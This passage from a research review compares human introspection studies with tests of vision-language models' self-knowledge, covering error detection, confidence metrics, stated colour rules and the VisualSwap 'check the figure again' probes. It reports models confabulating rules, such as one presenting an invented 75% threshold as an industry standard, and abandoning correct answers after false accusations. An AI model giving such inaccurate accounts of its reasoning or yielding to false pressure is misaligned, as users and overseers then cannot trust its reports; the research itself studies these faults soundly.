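| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three judgments, both groups' reports were useless. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than a report from an observer given a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues' definition of introspection for language models is close to this standard, with an added limit on computation.

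The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson admitted. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Some influences may have been real but minor, so people who named another reason may have been right about the main cause. The correlations in the table compare averages for only five details, so a single detail could change them a lot, and the averages can hide individuals who knew what had swayed them.

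*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the evidence selectively and that their new experiments did not rule out demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about what answer the researcher wants. For example, the student who blamed the power saw had just heard the experimenter apologise for it. Other critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes people supposedly can't report. These critics also reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes.

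The 1981 critique also objects to the comparison with observers. When readers and observers agree, both may have used the same general knowledge, or the readers may have consulted their own minds while the observers guessed well. Agreement doesn't show which happened, but it does show that the experimenter learned nothing extra by asking the readers, which is often what matters in practice.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she is attending to and what her current sensations are, and that she knows more than an observer about her emotions and plans. But they argued that she lacks access to the process that connects a stimulus to a response. They thought this was obvious for perception, where it would be absurd to ask someone how much she had relied on converging lines to judge depth. Their argument therefore casts much less doubt on a person's report that something "looked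 blue" than on her explanation that it looked blue "because of the shadow".

### The swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson could show that an item's position affected the choices of a group of shoppers, but not that it had decided any particular shopper's choice. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced a way to catch individual people explaining choices they hadn't made. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to revive a line of research that was often cited but that nobody had continued.

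The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs down and slid the chosen one across the table so that the participant could pick it up and explain the choice. Each of the 120 participants did this for 15 pairs. For three of those pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

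The team excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swapped trials. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting everything they said in interviews afterwards. The swaps were no easier to notice when the faces looked less alike. On the remaining trials, people mostly explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

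Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so they could not have been about the original choice. Others fitted only the original face. For example, one participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her for her smile. He evidently still remembered part of his real choice, and this influenced his answer. Among the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

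Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment but, for some choices, had an expert guide participants in describing how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps with this guidance, compared with the roughly 20% that people typically detect without it. The researchers conclude that we are usually unaware of how we decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

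Their result is strong evidence that people can miss a swap without having lost the information, but weaker evidence that they have access to their decision process. Careful questioning could have helped people spot the wrong photograph by fixing the chosen face more firmly in memory or by making them more alert. Johansson and colleagues expected that most people would see the swaps immediately if told to look for them. Detecting a swap also doesn't show that the guided descriptions were accurate about causes. To know that, researchers would need an independent measure of those causes.

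Another possibility is that people notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested 64 people with a computer version of the task. They swapped eight pictures per person and recorded pupil size. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, 10 of 41 participants objected to the first swap, but 31 identified it when asked afterwards. Ten participants never objected, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of those ten had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had just given reasons for whatever picture appeared.

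Those eight people knew they had chosen the other picture and were being cooperative, so they weren't confabulating in the ordinary sense. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) describe the usual interpretation of choice blindness, in which a person sincerely defends a choice she did not make, but these participants were not sincere. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report.

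The estimate is less secure for faces, which the original study used. In the second experiment, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported at first. Pupils widened after swaps in both experiments, but with faces they also widened after swaps that participants never reported. A wider pupil shows that the brain responded to the wrong picture, but as DB's case shows, a person may not know about a response in their brain.

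Social trust clearly plays some part in whether people report a mismatch. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that people were more likely to report one when the experimenter seemed unreliable. The detection rate also depends heavily on how detection is measured. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, an older computer study with 32 people in Singapore, participants flagged only 16.9% of the swaps as they happened, but three-quarters of them mentioned a problem at least once, either during the task or in answer to a general question at the end.

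So the 13% figure probably overstates how blind people are to their own choices, but that doesn't show that their explanations are reliable. If some people confabulate and others knowingly play along, and raters can't distinguish either group from people giving real reasons, a fluent explanation is even weaker evidence.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject the option they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) arranged for participants to receive the face they wanted after a movement that seemed wrong. Participants rejected it with very high confidence. Apparently they inferred their choice from where their hand had gone. A robot would be reasoning in much the same way if it read its own coordinates, found that they didn't fit the request and announced that it must have confused the cups.

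### From two pathways to one network

The split-brain experiment has a close counterpart in robots that use one network to talk and another to move. The talking network can explain a wrong movement as smoothly as the patient explained the shovel, although it receives none of the activations that produced the movement. An engineer can see this from the wiring diagram without running an experiment.

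A single vision-language model that produces both coordinates and words is harder to judge. It has no corpus callosum to cut, and the same layers process the pointing and the explanation. Sharing those layers might give the explanation better access to the information that guided the pointing, but doesn't guarantee it. DF's visual system held the angle of the slot accurately enough to guide her hand, while her reports showed little trace of it. A network could likewise use the difference between green and blue to compute a location and make no use of that computation when it later explains itself. DF's case shows that information can be good enough for action and unavailable for report, but not whether this happens in any particular network.

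Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers is easier to apply to robots because it makes no assumptions about anatomy. An observer model can replace the people who never saw a file. The objection about ties also applies, since a robot that does no better than the observer model might still be getting its answers from its own state.

Many ties also seem likely. Shoppers explained their choice of stockings with reasons that people in their culture consider good, and a language model trained on such explanations has probably learned the same theories about shadows, noise and distraction.

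The human advantage in reporting current perception does not transfer as readily to robots. When a person says that a cup looks blue, her listeners can rely on a long record of such reports varying sensibly with what is in front of the speaker, and they have eyes much like hers. A robot's report that it took the cup for blue has no such record to support it. Research on how well people sense their own errors and judge their confidence gives some idea of how to build such a record.

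Choice blindness is the hardest of these experiments to reproduce with a robot. An engineer could easily edit the transcript so that the robot seems to have pointed at the other cup, then ask it why. But a person whose choice is swapped still has a memory of her original choice, and the model has no such memory if the software recomputes the network's activations from the edited transcript. The model might defend the substituted cup because it has no record of choosing the first one, or reject it because the first one still fits the photograph and the request better. If it rejected the substituted cup for that reason, it would have detected the swap by redoing the task rather than by remembering its choice.

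Petitmengin's method has a similar problem. A skilled interviewer could ask the robot to describe, step by step, how it had settled on a cup, and the robot would probably give richer answers. But each answer would become part of the transcript, and the model could use it to produce the next one. To find out whether the questioning had recovered anything from the original error, the interviewer would have to ask an observer model that had never pointed the same questions.

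## How well people and models detect their own errors

A person who points at the green cup when asked for the blue one may correct herself before anyone complains, yet have no idea whether the shadow, the request or haste caused the mistake. She can detect the error using only a second estimate of where the blue cup is, if it disagrees with where she pointed. Explaining the error would require knowing what produced the first estimate, and people tend to confabulate about that.

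Detection is also much easier to test, because an experimenter can simply check whether the finger or the coordinates landed on the right cup.

### Slips that people catch on their own

Patrick Rabbitt began studying error detection in the 1960s, using simple tasks in which people made mistakes because they chose too quickly. Yeung and Summerfield review his findings in *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012). People reliably noticed and corrected their errors without any feedback. Some corrections came within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, too soon to be a reaction to seeing the wrong response. People made these corrections even after Rabbitt told them not to.

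Participants caught fewer errors when the stimulus appeared only briefly or when the next one followed quickly. Rabbitt concluded that the brain keeps processing a stimulus after the hand has responded. He compared this to a committee announcing a decision before all the votes are in, then finding that the late votes go the other way.

A later experiment by Resulaj and colleagues showed this happening in mid-movement. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting and moved a handle towards one of two targets about 20 cm away. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved, but people sometimes swerved to the other target, and these changes corrected errors more often than they introduced them. Participants must have been using evidence that had reached their eyes before they moved but had not yet influenced their first choice.

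People can correct an error without noticing it. Reporting an error takes longer than correcting it, and distraction and old age impair reporting more than correction. Scalp recordings also show different electrical signals for the two. The error-related negativity appears within 100 milliseconds of a wrong response and is associated with fast correction. The error positivity, a later wave, is associated with awareness of the error. In some eye-movement tasks, people corrected all of their errors but noticed only half. The error-related negativity was equally large whether or not they noticed, while the error positivity appeared reliably only when they did. So if a robot's arm swerved from the green cup to the blue one, that alone wouldn't show that the robot could report a mistake.

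How often people notice their errors also depends on the kind of error. They usually know when they have made an easy choice wrongly under time pressure. When the stimulus is hard to make out, they are often unsure but rarely certain that they erred. A woman who picked the green cup in a hurry would probably notice her mistake, but she probably wouldn't if the cup had looked blue to her in the shadow.

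### Does noticing an error take a second-order process?

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models of how an agent could arrive at its confidence. Let $d = 1$ if the blue cup is on the right and $d = -1$ if it is on the left. The agent receives a noisy piece of evidence $X_{act}$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and points right if $X_{act}$ is positive. In the simplest first-order model, the same number also sets the agent's confidence. If the blue cup is equally likely to be on either side, the probability that the agent chose correctly is

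$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}}$$

The agent's confidence that it chose the right cup can't fall below 0.5, because if the evidence had favoured the other cup, the agent would have pointed there instead. It can be unsure, but it can never conclude that it has probably made a mistake.

The postdecisional model, which roughly corresponds to Rabbitt's committee, adds evidence that arrives after the choice, so confidence depends on $X_{conf} = X_{act} + X_{new}$. The total can change sign after the agent has pointed, and the agent's confidence can then drop below one half.

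In the second-order model, $X_{act}$ and $X_{conf}$ are separate samples with correlation $\rho$. The agent can't directly access $X_{act}$, the evidence behind its action, so it infers it from $X_{conf}$, the action itself and how reliable it thinks it is. Fleming and Daw point out that a person would use the same calculation to judge someone else's choice. If the samples are equally noisy and $\rho$ reaches 1, they are identical and the model reduces to the first-order one. The agent then can't detect its errors, because $X_{conf}$ adds no information to $X_{act}$.

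The agent in this model treats its own action as a clue, so it should judge itself better after acting than before. Siedlecka and colleagues had already tested this with anagrams and found that participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when they reported it after deciding.

If a robot spontaneously said "I think I got that wrong", it would be doing something the simplest first-order model can't. But the postdecisional model could do the same by processing the picture for longer, without representing its own decision. Confidence that rises and falls with accuracy is even weaker evidence of second-order computation, because all three models predict it. Singh and colleagues raise the same problem for claims about language models. Fleming and Daw claim only that some of the human data fit second-order computation, not that people always use it.

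### Scoring an agent's confidence

Psychologists call the original task type 1 and the judgment about one's own answer type 2. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers on which the agent says it is sure. The type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers on which it says so. In an invented example, two robots each point 100 times and get 80 right.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
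| Says "sure" on the 80 right trials | 72 | 76 |
| Says "sure" on the 20 wrong trials | 6 | 19 |
| Type-2 hit rate | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Type-2 false-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy when "sure" | 92% | 80% |
| Accuracy when not "sure" | 36% | 80% |

Robot B has a higher hit rate than Robot A, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify its errors, because it is right 80% of the time whether it reports being sure or unsure. Robot A's reports are more useful for this, so someone should check the cup when it reports being unsure.

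A hypothetical Robot C says "80% sure" on every trial and is right on 80% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but it has no metacognitive sensitivity, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the reverse case, a hypothetical participant who gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. That participant is very overconfident but has perfect sensitivity.

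With finer confidence scales, researchers move the cut-off for "sure" along the scale and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting. The area under this curve, the type-2 AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Robot A scores 0.80, while B and C score 0.50, the same as guessing.

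The trouble with this area is that it tends to be larger on easy tasks. An agent with clear evidence has more to base its confidence on, so it can get a better score without being any better at judging itself. Meta-d′ corrects for this. It starts from d′, the standard measure of how well an agent tells two kinds of stimuli apart:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

These are type-1 rates, such as how often the robot points right when the blue cup is on the right and how often it points right when the cup isn't there. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations. An unbiased robot that gets 80% right has a d′ of about 1.68. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the agent's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. It is 1 if the agent's confidence uses all of the evidence behind its choices and lower if it uses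 only some of it.

Robot A detects its own errors better than its pointing accuracy would predict. An ideal first-order agent with the same accuracy that said "sure" on 72 of its right trials would also say it on about 14 of its 20 wrong ones, but Robot A said it on only 6. Its meta-d′ is about 3.1 and its M-ratio about 1.9, so its confidence must draw on information that its pointing didn't use, perhaps from a second look. Fleming and Daw say that human M-ratios above 1 are also common in their experience, and in their simulations such values go together with error detection. Others have suggested that the human values may be artefacts of estimation.

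The M-ratio also has limitations. It assumes a choice between two options and normally distributed noise, and researchers have recently challenged the idea that it is fully independent of accuracy and of a general tendency to be confident.

### How much models know about their errors

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, reported an encouraging early result. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that summarises findings of this kind, models gave well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions, judged the correctness of their own answers rather well, and could be trained to predict whether they would know an answer. But the overview adds that models mostly overstate their confidence when they state it in words.

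Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, or whether it was missing a "the", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 trials per task, the M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings carried information about accuracy, but less than the models' answers implied was available. The comparison between models also depended on the measure. DeepSeek had a larger type-2 AUROC on the positive-or-negative task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower M-ratio, because DeepSeek's task was easier for it.

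Those were text tasks, and no people took them for comparison. An M-ratio below 1 is also no reason to think the models had anything beyond first-order evidence. The researchers explicitly leave open whether the models monitor themselves.

Vision-language models seem to be worse at assessing their own vision. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 33 of them to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task, such as counting, reading text or judging depth. The 26 open models in the main analysis predicted 84% on average and achieved 72%. Two of the strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 percentage points.

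The more serious failure was in predicting which tasks would be hard. When two kinds of task were compared, the open models correctly predicted which one they were worse at only 52% of the time. Using the average of the other models' real accuracy gave the right answer 94% of the time, since tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for all of them. Like Robot C, GPT-6.1 Terra was good at predicting its average accuracy but poor at predicting when it would fail. It predicted 86% overall and got 87%, but it expected to do worst at finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

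A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it produces. Kim and Moon averaged these probabilities over five answers of each kind, and the averages tracked weaknesses specific to the individual model better than the predictions it made before answering. The confidence that the model stated in words right after each answer reflected little of this information.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) suggests one reason. Qwen3-VL-8B had to describe an image, reason about it and then rate its confidence in its vision and in its reasoning separately, on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers varied parts of what the model had written, the spread of its vision scores barely changed in roughly 64–73% of cases. Training designed to improve calibration raised that share to 70–79%. A model can evidently learn to give better-calibrated scores without basing them more closely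 on what it has just written about the image.

### Detecting a box around the wrong object

None of these measurements involves the constructed robot's mistake, which was to locate the wrong object. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a very similar mistake in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*. They gave models a photograph and a phrase describing one thing in it, and asked them for the coordinates of a box around that thing. Depending on the model, 28% to 48% of errors were boxes on a different object.

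The probability that a model assigned to its own coordinates only weakly predicted whether the box was right, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.67. Asking again is not a reliable fix, because on four models, between 21% and 48% of the errors stayed in the same place across seven altered views of the picture. A robot that consistently mistook the green cup for the blue one would keep pointing at it and so would appear certain.

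Cui and colleagues found a better signal in the activations. They fitted a linear map that uses a model's internal state just before it writes the coordinates to predict which box it will write. On three of the models, the predicted boxes were right only 39–47% of the time, compared with 85–88% for the written ones. But when the predicted and written boxes were far apart, the written one was more likely to be on the wrong object.

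Suppose an engineer can review only a fifth of the answers. Reviewing a random fifth catches 20% of the wrong-object errors, and reviewing the answers with the least probable coordinates catches 31%. Choosing answers with a probe trained to predict how unstable each one is catches 51%, and adding the disagreement between the boxes raises that to 61%. The share of all errors caught hardly changes, so the gain is in catching wrong-object errors, which are the ones that matter to a robot that only has to pick the right cup. The method also helped somewhat when three of the models gave points instead of boxes.

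Comparing two models' answers resembles Fleming and Daw's second-order setup, where even a noisy second estimate helps if it is partly independent of the first. But here an engineer makes the comparison from outside, and the models don't report it. Much of the signal from disagreement also reflects how hard the item is for any model. In 61% of cases where one model found the right object and another boxed the wrong one, the disagreement identified which model had erred, compared with 50% for guessing.

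### Taking a second look

A model that can't report a doubt unprompted may still find its mistake when it has to check its work. Liao, Mahmood and colleagues tested this in *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) by asking models to name what was in a marked region of a picture. Telling a model to review and refine its answer carefully could lower its accuracy by as much as 10 points. They got better results by cropping the picture or highlighting the object and having the same model judge whether its answer was right. Repeating this raised accuracy by up to 5 points, and the later version of the study, *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?* (2025), reports gains of up to 8.4 points.

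The models of that time also made mistakes when the researchers gave them the correct name and they only had to repeat it. LLaVA-1.5 got 95% right and CogVLM got 77%.

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, are much more pessimistic about models correcting their own boxes. They had Qwen3-VL-4B draw a box around an object, then twice showed it the picture with its latest box in red and asked for a better one. After training on this procedure, counting the best of the three boxes for each picture raised the model's score from 79.6% to 82.0%, but picking the best box requires knowing the correct answer. Taking the last box gave 64.0%, or 73.9% after further training by reinforcement learning. Every rule they tried that a real system could use did worse than keeping the first box.

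The model could sometimes produce a better box, but it couldn't identify which one was better. When the researchers asked it whether the red box was correct, its confidence correlated only weakly (about 0.22) with how well the box fitted. Its average probability for "yes" was around 0.40, even though most of the boxes were right. In one picture, it chose the wrong motorcycle at every step with about 95% confidence.

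The model also made little use of the red box. Drawing the correct box on the picture corrected only 14–18% of the initial misses, compared with 11–13% when the researchers redrew the model's own box. This is one small model, so larger ones may well do better. Liao and colleagues also gave their checker an easier task, since a crop removes most of the distractions that a drawn box leaves in.

*ReGround* (2026) describes a method in which a model diagnoses its own reasoning and then receives the same picture again as fresh input in a new turn. The paper reports that good training data without the repeated picture produced negligible gains. This fits the postdecisional model, in which an agent finds its mistake because more evidence comes in. Looking again is sensible for a robot before it moves its arm, even if it learns about the cups rather than about itself.

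### "That's wrong"

The constructed robot admitted its mistake only after someone raised it. A user's complaint is strong evidence of an error, so a model can agree with it without having detected anything. To test whether a model detects its own errors, an experimenter has to complain about correct answers as well.

Type-2 rates can also be calculated from admissions of error instead of "sure" responses. Suppose that after each of 100 trials we tell a robot it was wrong, and it admits a mistake on 19 of the 20 trials it got wrong and 76 of the 80 it got right. Both rates are 0.95, so its admissions give no information about whether it was actually wrong.

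Models give in when they are falsely told they made a mistake. In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) falsely told o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash that their answers to questions about images, diagrams and charts were wrong. Accuracy fell by 25–29% on average, even though these models reason step by step before they answer. *Don't Deceive Me* (2025) includes cases in which models located an object correctly, then changed their answer after a false denial. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after such denials was about 25%, and a method that redirects the model's attention raised it to only 43%.

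All of these models are old, and newer ones may keep their answers more often when challenged. That alone wouldn't prove much, since a model that never changes its answer is no more sensitive to its own errors than one that always does. The form of the complaint may also affect whether a model changes its answer. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026), which tests video models, separates flat denial from appeals to authority and from emotional pressure. A robot in someone's kitchen could easily encounter all three.

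A false accusation can also test a robot's explanations. After the robot correctly points at the blue cup, an experimenter tells it that it pointed at the green one and asks why. The robot made no error, so it has no cause to report. If it still answers "I mistook the green cup for the blue one because of the shadow", the explanation is a confabulation, and the same explanation deserves much less trust on trials where the robot did pick the wrong cup.

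## Behavioural tests of what vision-language models say they see

A false accusation tests a model's explanation after the event. Experimenters can also have the model say beforehand what it will do. It might state the rule it uses to judge colours, or say partway through a problem that it will look at the picture again. The experimenter then chooses images for which the model's answers are likely to show whether the statement was false.

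### How red does an apple have to be?

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, asked five models and 173 people how much of an object has to be a given colour before they would call the object that colour. The researchers then had both groups name the colours of partly coloured drawings, and compared the answers with the stated rules.

The Graded Color Attribution test uses black-and-white outline drawings of 220 objects and 25 shapes. A program filled in small squares at random until colour covered a chosen share of the object, from 0 to 100%. Some objects got their usual colour (a red ant) and others an unusual one (a blue strawberry). The shapes, such as pentagons, have no usual colour.

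Suppose a model states a threshold of $X$% and an object is $Y$% coloured. The model's answer is faithful to its rule if it names the colour when $Y \ge X$ and says "white" when $Y < X$. Nobody can say what the right threshold is, so the model's answers can only be judged against the threshold it stated.

GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour associations. This figure seems to cover the levels of colouring at which it broke the rule most often, rather than all the drawings. Nearly any threshold gives the same answer when an object is almost blank or almost fully coloured, so the violations were concentrated in drawings where between 20% and 50% of the object was coloured.

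The models mostly erred by naming an object's usual colour when too little of it was coloured. When only 20% of an object had its usual colour, all five models gave that colour for most objects, while about 70% of people's answers were "white". Four of the models also named a colour for 15–25% of the objects that had no colour. Claude Opus 4.6 and the people never did this.

The table's first three numeric columns give the average gap, in percentage points, between how often a model named the colour and how often its rule required it to. The last column gives the fitted rise in the stated threshold from a blank object to one fully covered in its usual colour.

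| Model | Usual colour | Unusual colour | Shapes | Rise in stated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25 | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33 | 31 | 23 | 28 |

Every model followed its rule less closely for objects than for shapes. The objects have more black lines inside them, which might have caused this difference, so Nemitz and colleagues also compared drawings with similar amounts of ink. Claude Opus 4.6 was still 5 points less faithful to its rule on objects in their usual colours than on shapes, and the other models were 25 to 32 points less faithful. What a model has learned about an object, such as an apple, evidently affects the colour it reports for a drawing of that object, whatever rule it has just stated.

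The stated rules also varied with the image. Models tended to state a higher threshold after seeing a more heavily coloured drawing, but this drift disappeared when they stated their rule before seeing any picture. Nemitz and colleagues conclude that the models make up their rules in response to the image instead of retrieving a fixed criterion. But a model with a stable rule doesn't necessarily follow it. GPT-5's stated threshold hardly changed, yet it broke its rule more often than Claude Opus 4.6, whose threshold changed more.

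Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most faithful of the five, gave very different accounts of one apple that was 10% red:

- When it had to give a rule and a colour together, it set the threshold at 30% and called the apple red.
- When it saw the apple and gave the rule first, it estimated that 15–25% was red, set the threshold at 30%, described the apple as mostly white, and then called it red.
- When it gave the colour first, it said white, then produced a threshold of 75% and presented this as an industry standard.
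- When it gave the rule before seeing the apple, it set the threshold at 65% and called the apple white.

Like the model that gave the colour first, the constructed robot has to explain an answer it has already given. The model's 75% rule is fully consistent with its answer, "white", but the model produced no such rule in the other three conversations. An experimenter who saw only the conversation with the rule would have counted the explanation as faithful.

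A model might also break its rule because it misjudges how much of the object is coloured, so the researchers asked the models directly for the percentage. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the true values, so poor estimates probably don't explain their violations. The other three models tended to overestimate, which could explain some of theirs. However, an accurate answer to a direct question doesn't show that the model used that estimate when it named the colour.

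### Do people follow their own rules?

Nemitz and colleagues claim that people, unlike models, are faithful to the rules they state. Each participant judged 90 drawings by choosing between white, the added colour and a colour that wasn't in the drawing. One group stated their threshold before seeing the drawings and the other stated it afterwards.

| When people stated their rule | Threshold they stated | Threshold they applied |
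|---|---|---|
| Before the drawings | 60% | 33% |
| After the drawings | 52% | 26% |

People often broke their own rules, if those rules are taken literally. Their faithfulness fell to about 30% for half-coloured drawings, no better than GPT-5-mini at its worst. The researchers defend them by arguing that people overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. If an apple that is one-third red looks 60% red to someone, she can call it red and still be sincerely following a rule that requires 60%.

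For this to work, people would have to overestimate by about 26 or 27 percentage points. The research that Nemitz and colleagues cite found overestimates of 10–20%. Even if those figures are percentage points, they fall 6 to 17 points short. Scattered squares may look like more colour than a solid patch of the same area, so the participants could have overestimated by more than people did in the earlier research. But the researchers report estimates of coverage for the models and not for the people, even though the people's faithfulness depends on their estimates.

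The defence also requires that the stated rule guided people's judgments. The researchers point out that the group that stated a higher threshold also applied a higher one, with a ratio of roughly 2:1 in both groups. But the people who stated their rule last had already judged every drawing, so the question can't have influenced them. The people who stated it first had just been thinking about percentages of pixels, which might have made them stricter regardless of the number they chose. The evidence would be more convincing if, within one group, people who stated 80% waited for more colour than people who stated 40%. The stated thresholds varied widely enough for this comparison, but the argument for faithfulness relies on group averages.

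Nemitz and colleagues also scored people's faithfulness against the thresholds people had actually applied, and report that it stayed above 80%. This shows that people were consistent. Any person or model that always switches from "white" to "red" at the same point, such as 20%, will do well on this measure, whatever rule they stated.

Alternatively, people may have estimated the colour well enough but used a different criterion from the one they described. Red is arguably the more informative answer for an apple that is one-third red, since the white could just be the paper. If they answered on that basis, they misreported their reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did with the stockings. The study can't establish which explanation is right.

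It does show a difference between people and models that doesn't depend on this defence. People applied about the same threshold to apples, blue strawberries and pentagons, whereas the models' answers depended heavily on what the object was. This is good evidence that learned associations make the models, but not people, depart from their stated rules, though it isn't evidence that people know their own rules.

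### "Let me check the figure again"

Models that write out their reasoning often interrupt themselves with a remark like "wait, let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such remarks lead to a second look. Their method, VisualSwap, works as follows:

1. The model receives a picture and a question, and writes out its reasoning.
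2. The researchers add a sentence about checking the figure to the end of that reasoning, as though the model had written it. At the same time, they replace the picture with a very similar one that has a different correct answer.
3. The model continues writing from there.

The software reprocesses the whole conversation with the new picture, so the model has full access to it. Only the model's own text still describes the old one. The cost of the swap is

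$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{base}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{probe}}$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy when it sees the new picture from the start, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{probe}}$ is its accuracy after the swap.

The researchers made 800 pairs of pictures from four existing benchmarks, mostly of mathematical diagrams, charts and exam questions. In one pair, an angle changed from 60° to 50°, but the model kept calculating with 60°. In another, the question involved subtracting the purple objects in a scene. A cyan cube replaced a purple one, but the model still counted the purple cube.

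They also tried a version in which the model finishes its first answer, the picture changes, and a user tells the model to check the image again.

| Model | New picture from the start | After the model's own remark | After a user's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
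| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The largest model evidently could see what was in the new picture, because it answered 85.4% of the questions correctly once a user told it to look. After its own remark, it got only 34.1% right. (One table in the paper lists 88.8% as the accuracy for the old picture and 84.4% for the new one, but the paper's other counts fit the opposite labelling. The drop is at least 50 points either way.)

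All 15 models in the main experiment lost accuracy after the swap. "Thinking" variants, which developers train to reason at length before answering, usually lost much more than the "Instruct" variants of the same models. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48 points, while the Instruct version lost 18. Larger models were not reliably better.

The longer reasoning probably explains much of this, because a model that writes more before it checks has more earlier text to rely on. On a set of geometry problems, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 96.5% when the researchers removed all of its earlier reasoning, 58.5% when they kept a quarter of it, and 22.5% when they kept all of it.

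### Does the model look at the picture?

Shi and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each earlier piece of its input when it produces the next piece of text. Within one layer, their score for attention to the image at step $t$ is

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{image}} w_{ij}(t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer, and $w_{ij}(t)$ is the weight that head $j$ gives to image token $i$. The researchers averaged the score over the 100 tokens before and after the remark or instruction.

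In one layer of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the score for attention to the picture rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own remark and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's instruction. The researchers emphasise that the second increase is about twice as large, but attention also rose after the model's own remark, and much of the difference between the increases comes from their starting points. Two layers later, attention reached almost the same level in both cases (1.20 and 1.21), but accuracy was 34% in one and 85% in the other, so the amount of attention can't fully explain the difference in accuracy.

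An intervention gives better evidence that it is part of the explanation. When the researchers doubled the weights on the image while the model continued its answer, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, still below the 67.5% it reached after a user's instruction. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, a 2026 paper on directing models' attention, inserts a new crop of the picture when the model becomes uncertain, instead of relying on a phrase to make it look again.

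### Is it fair to swap the picture?

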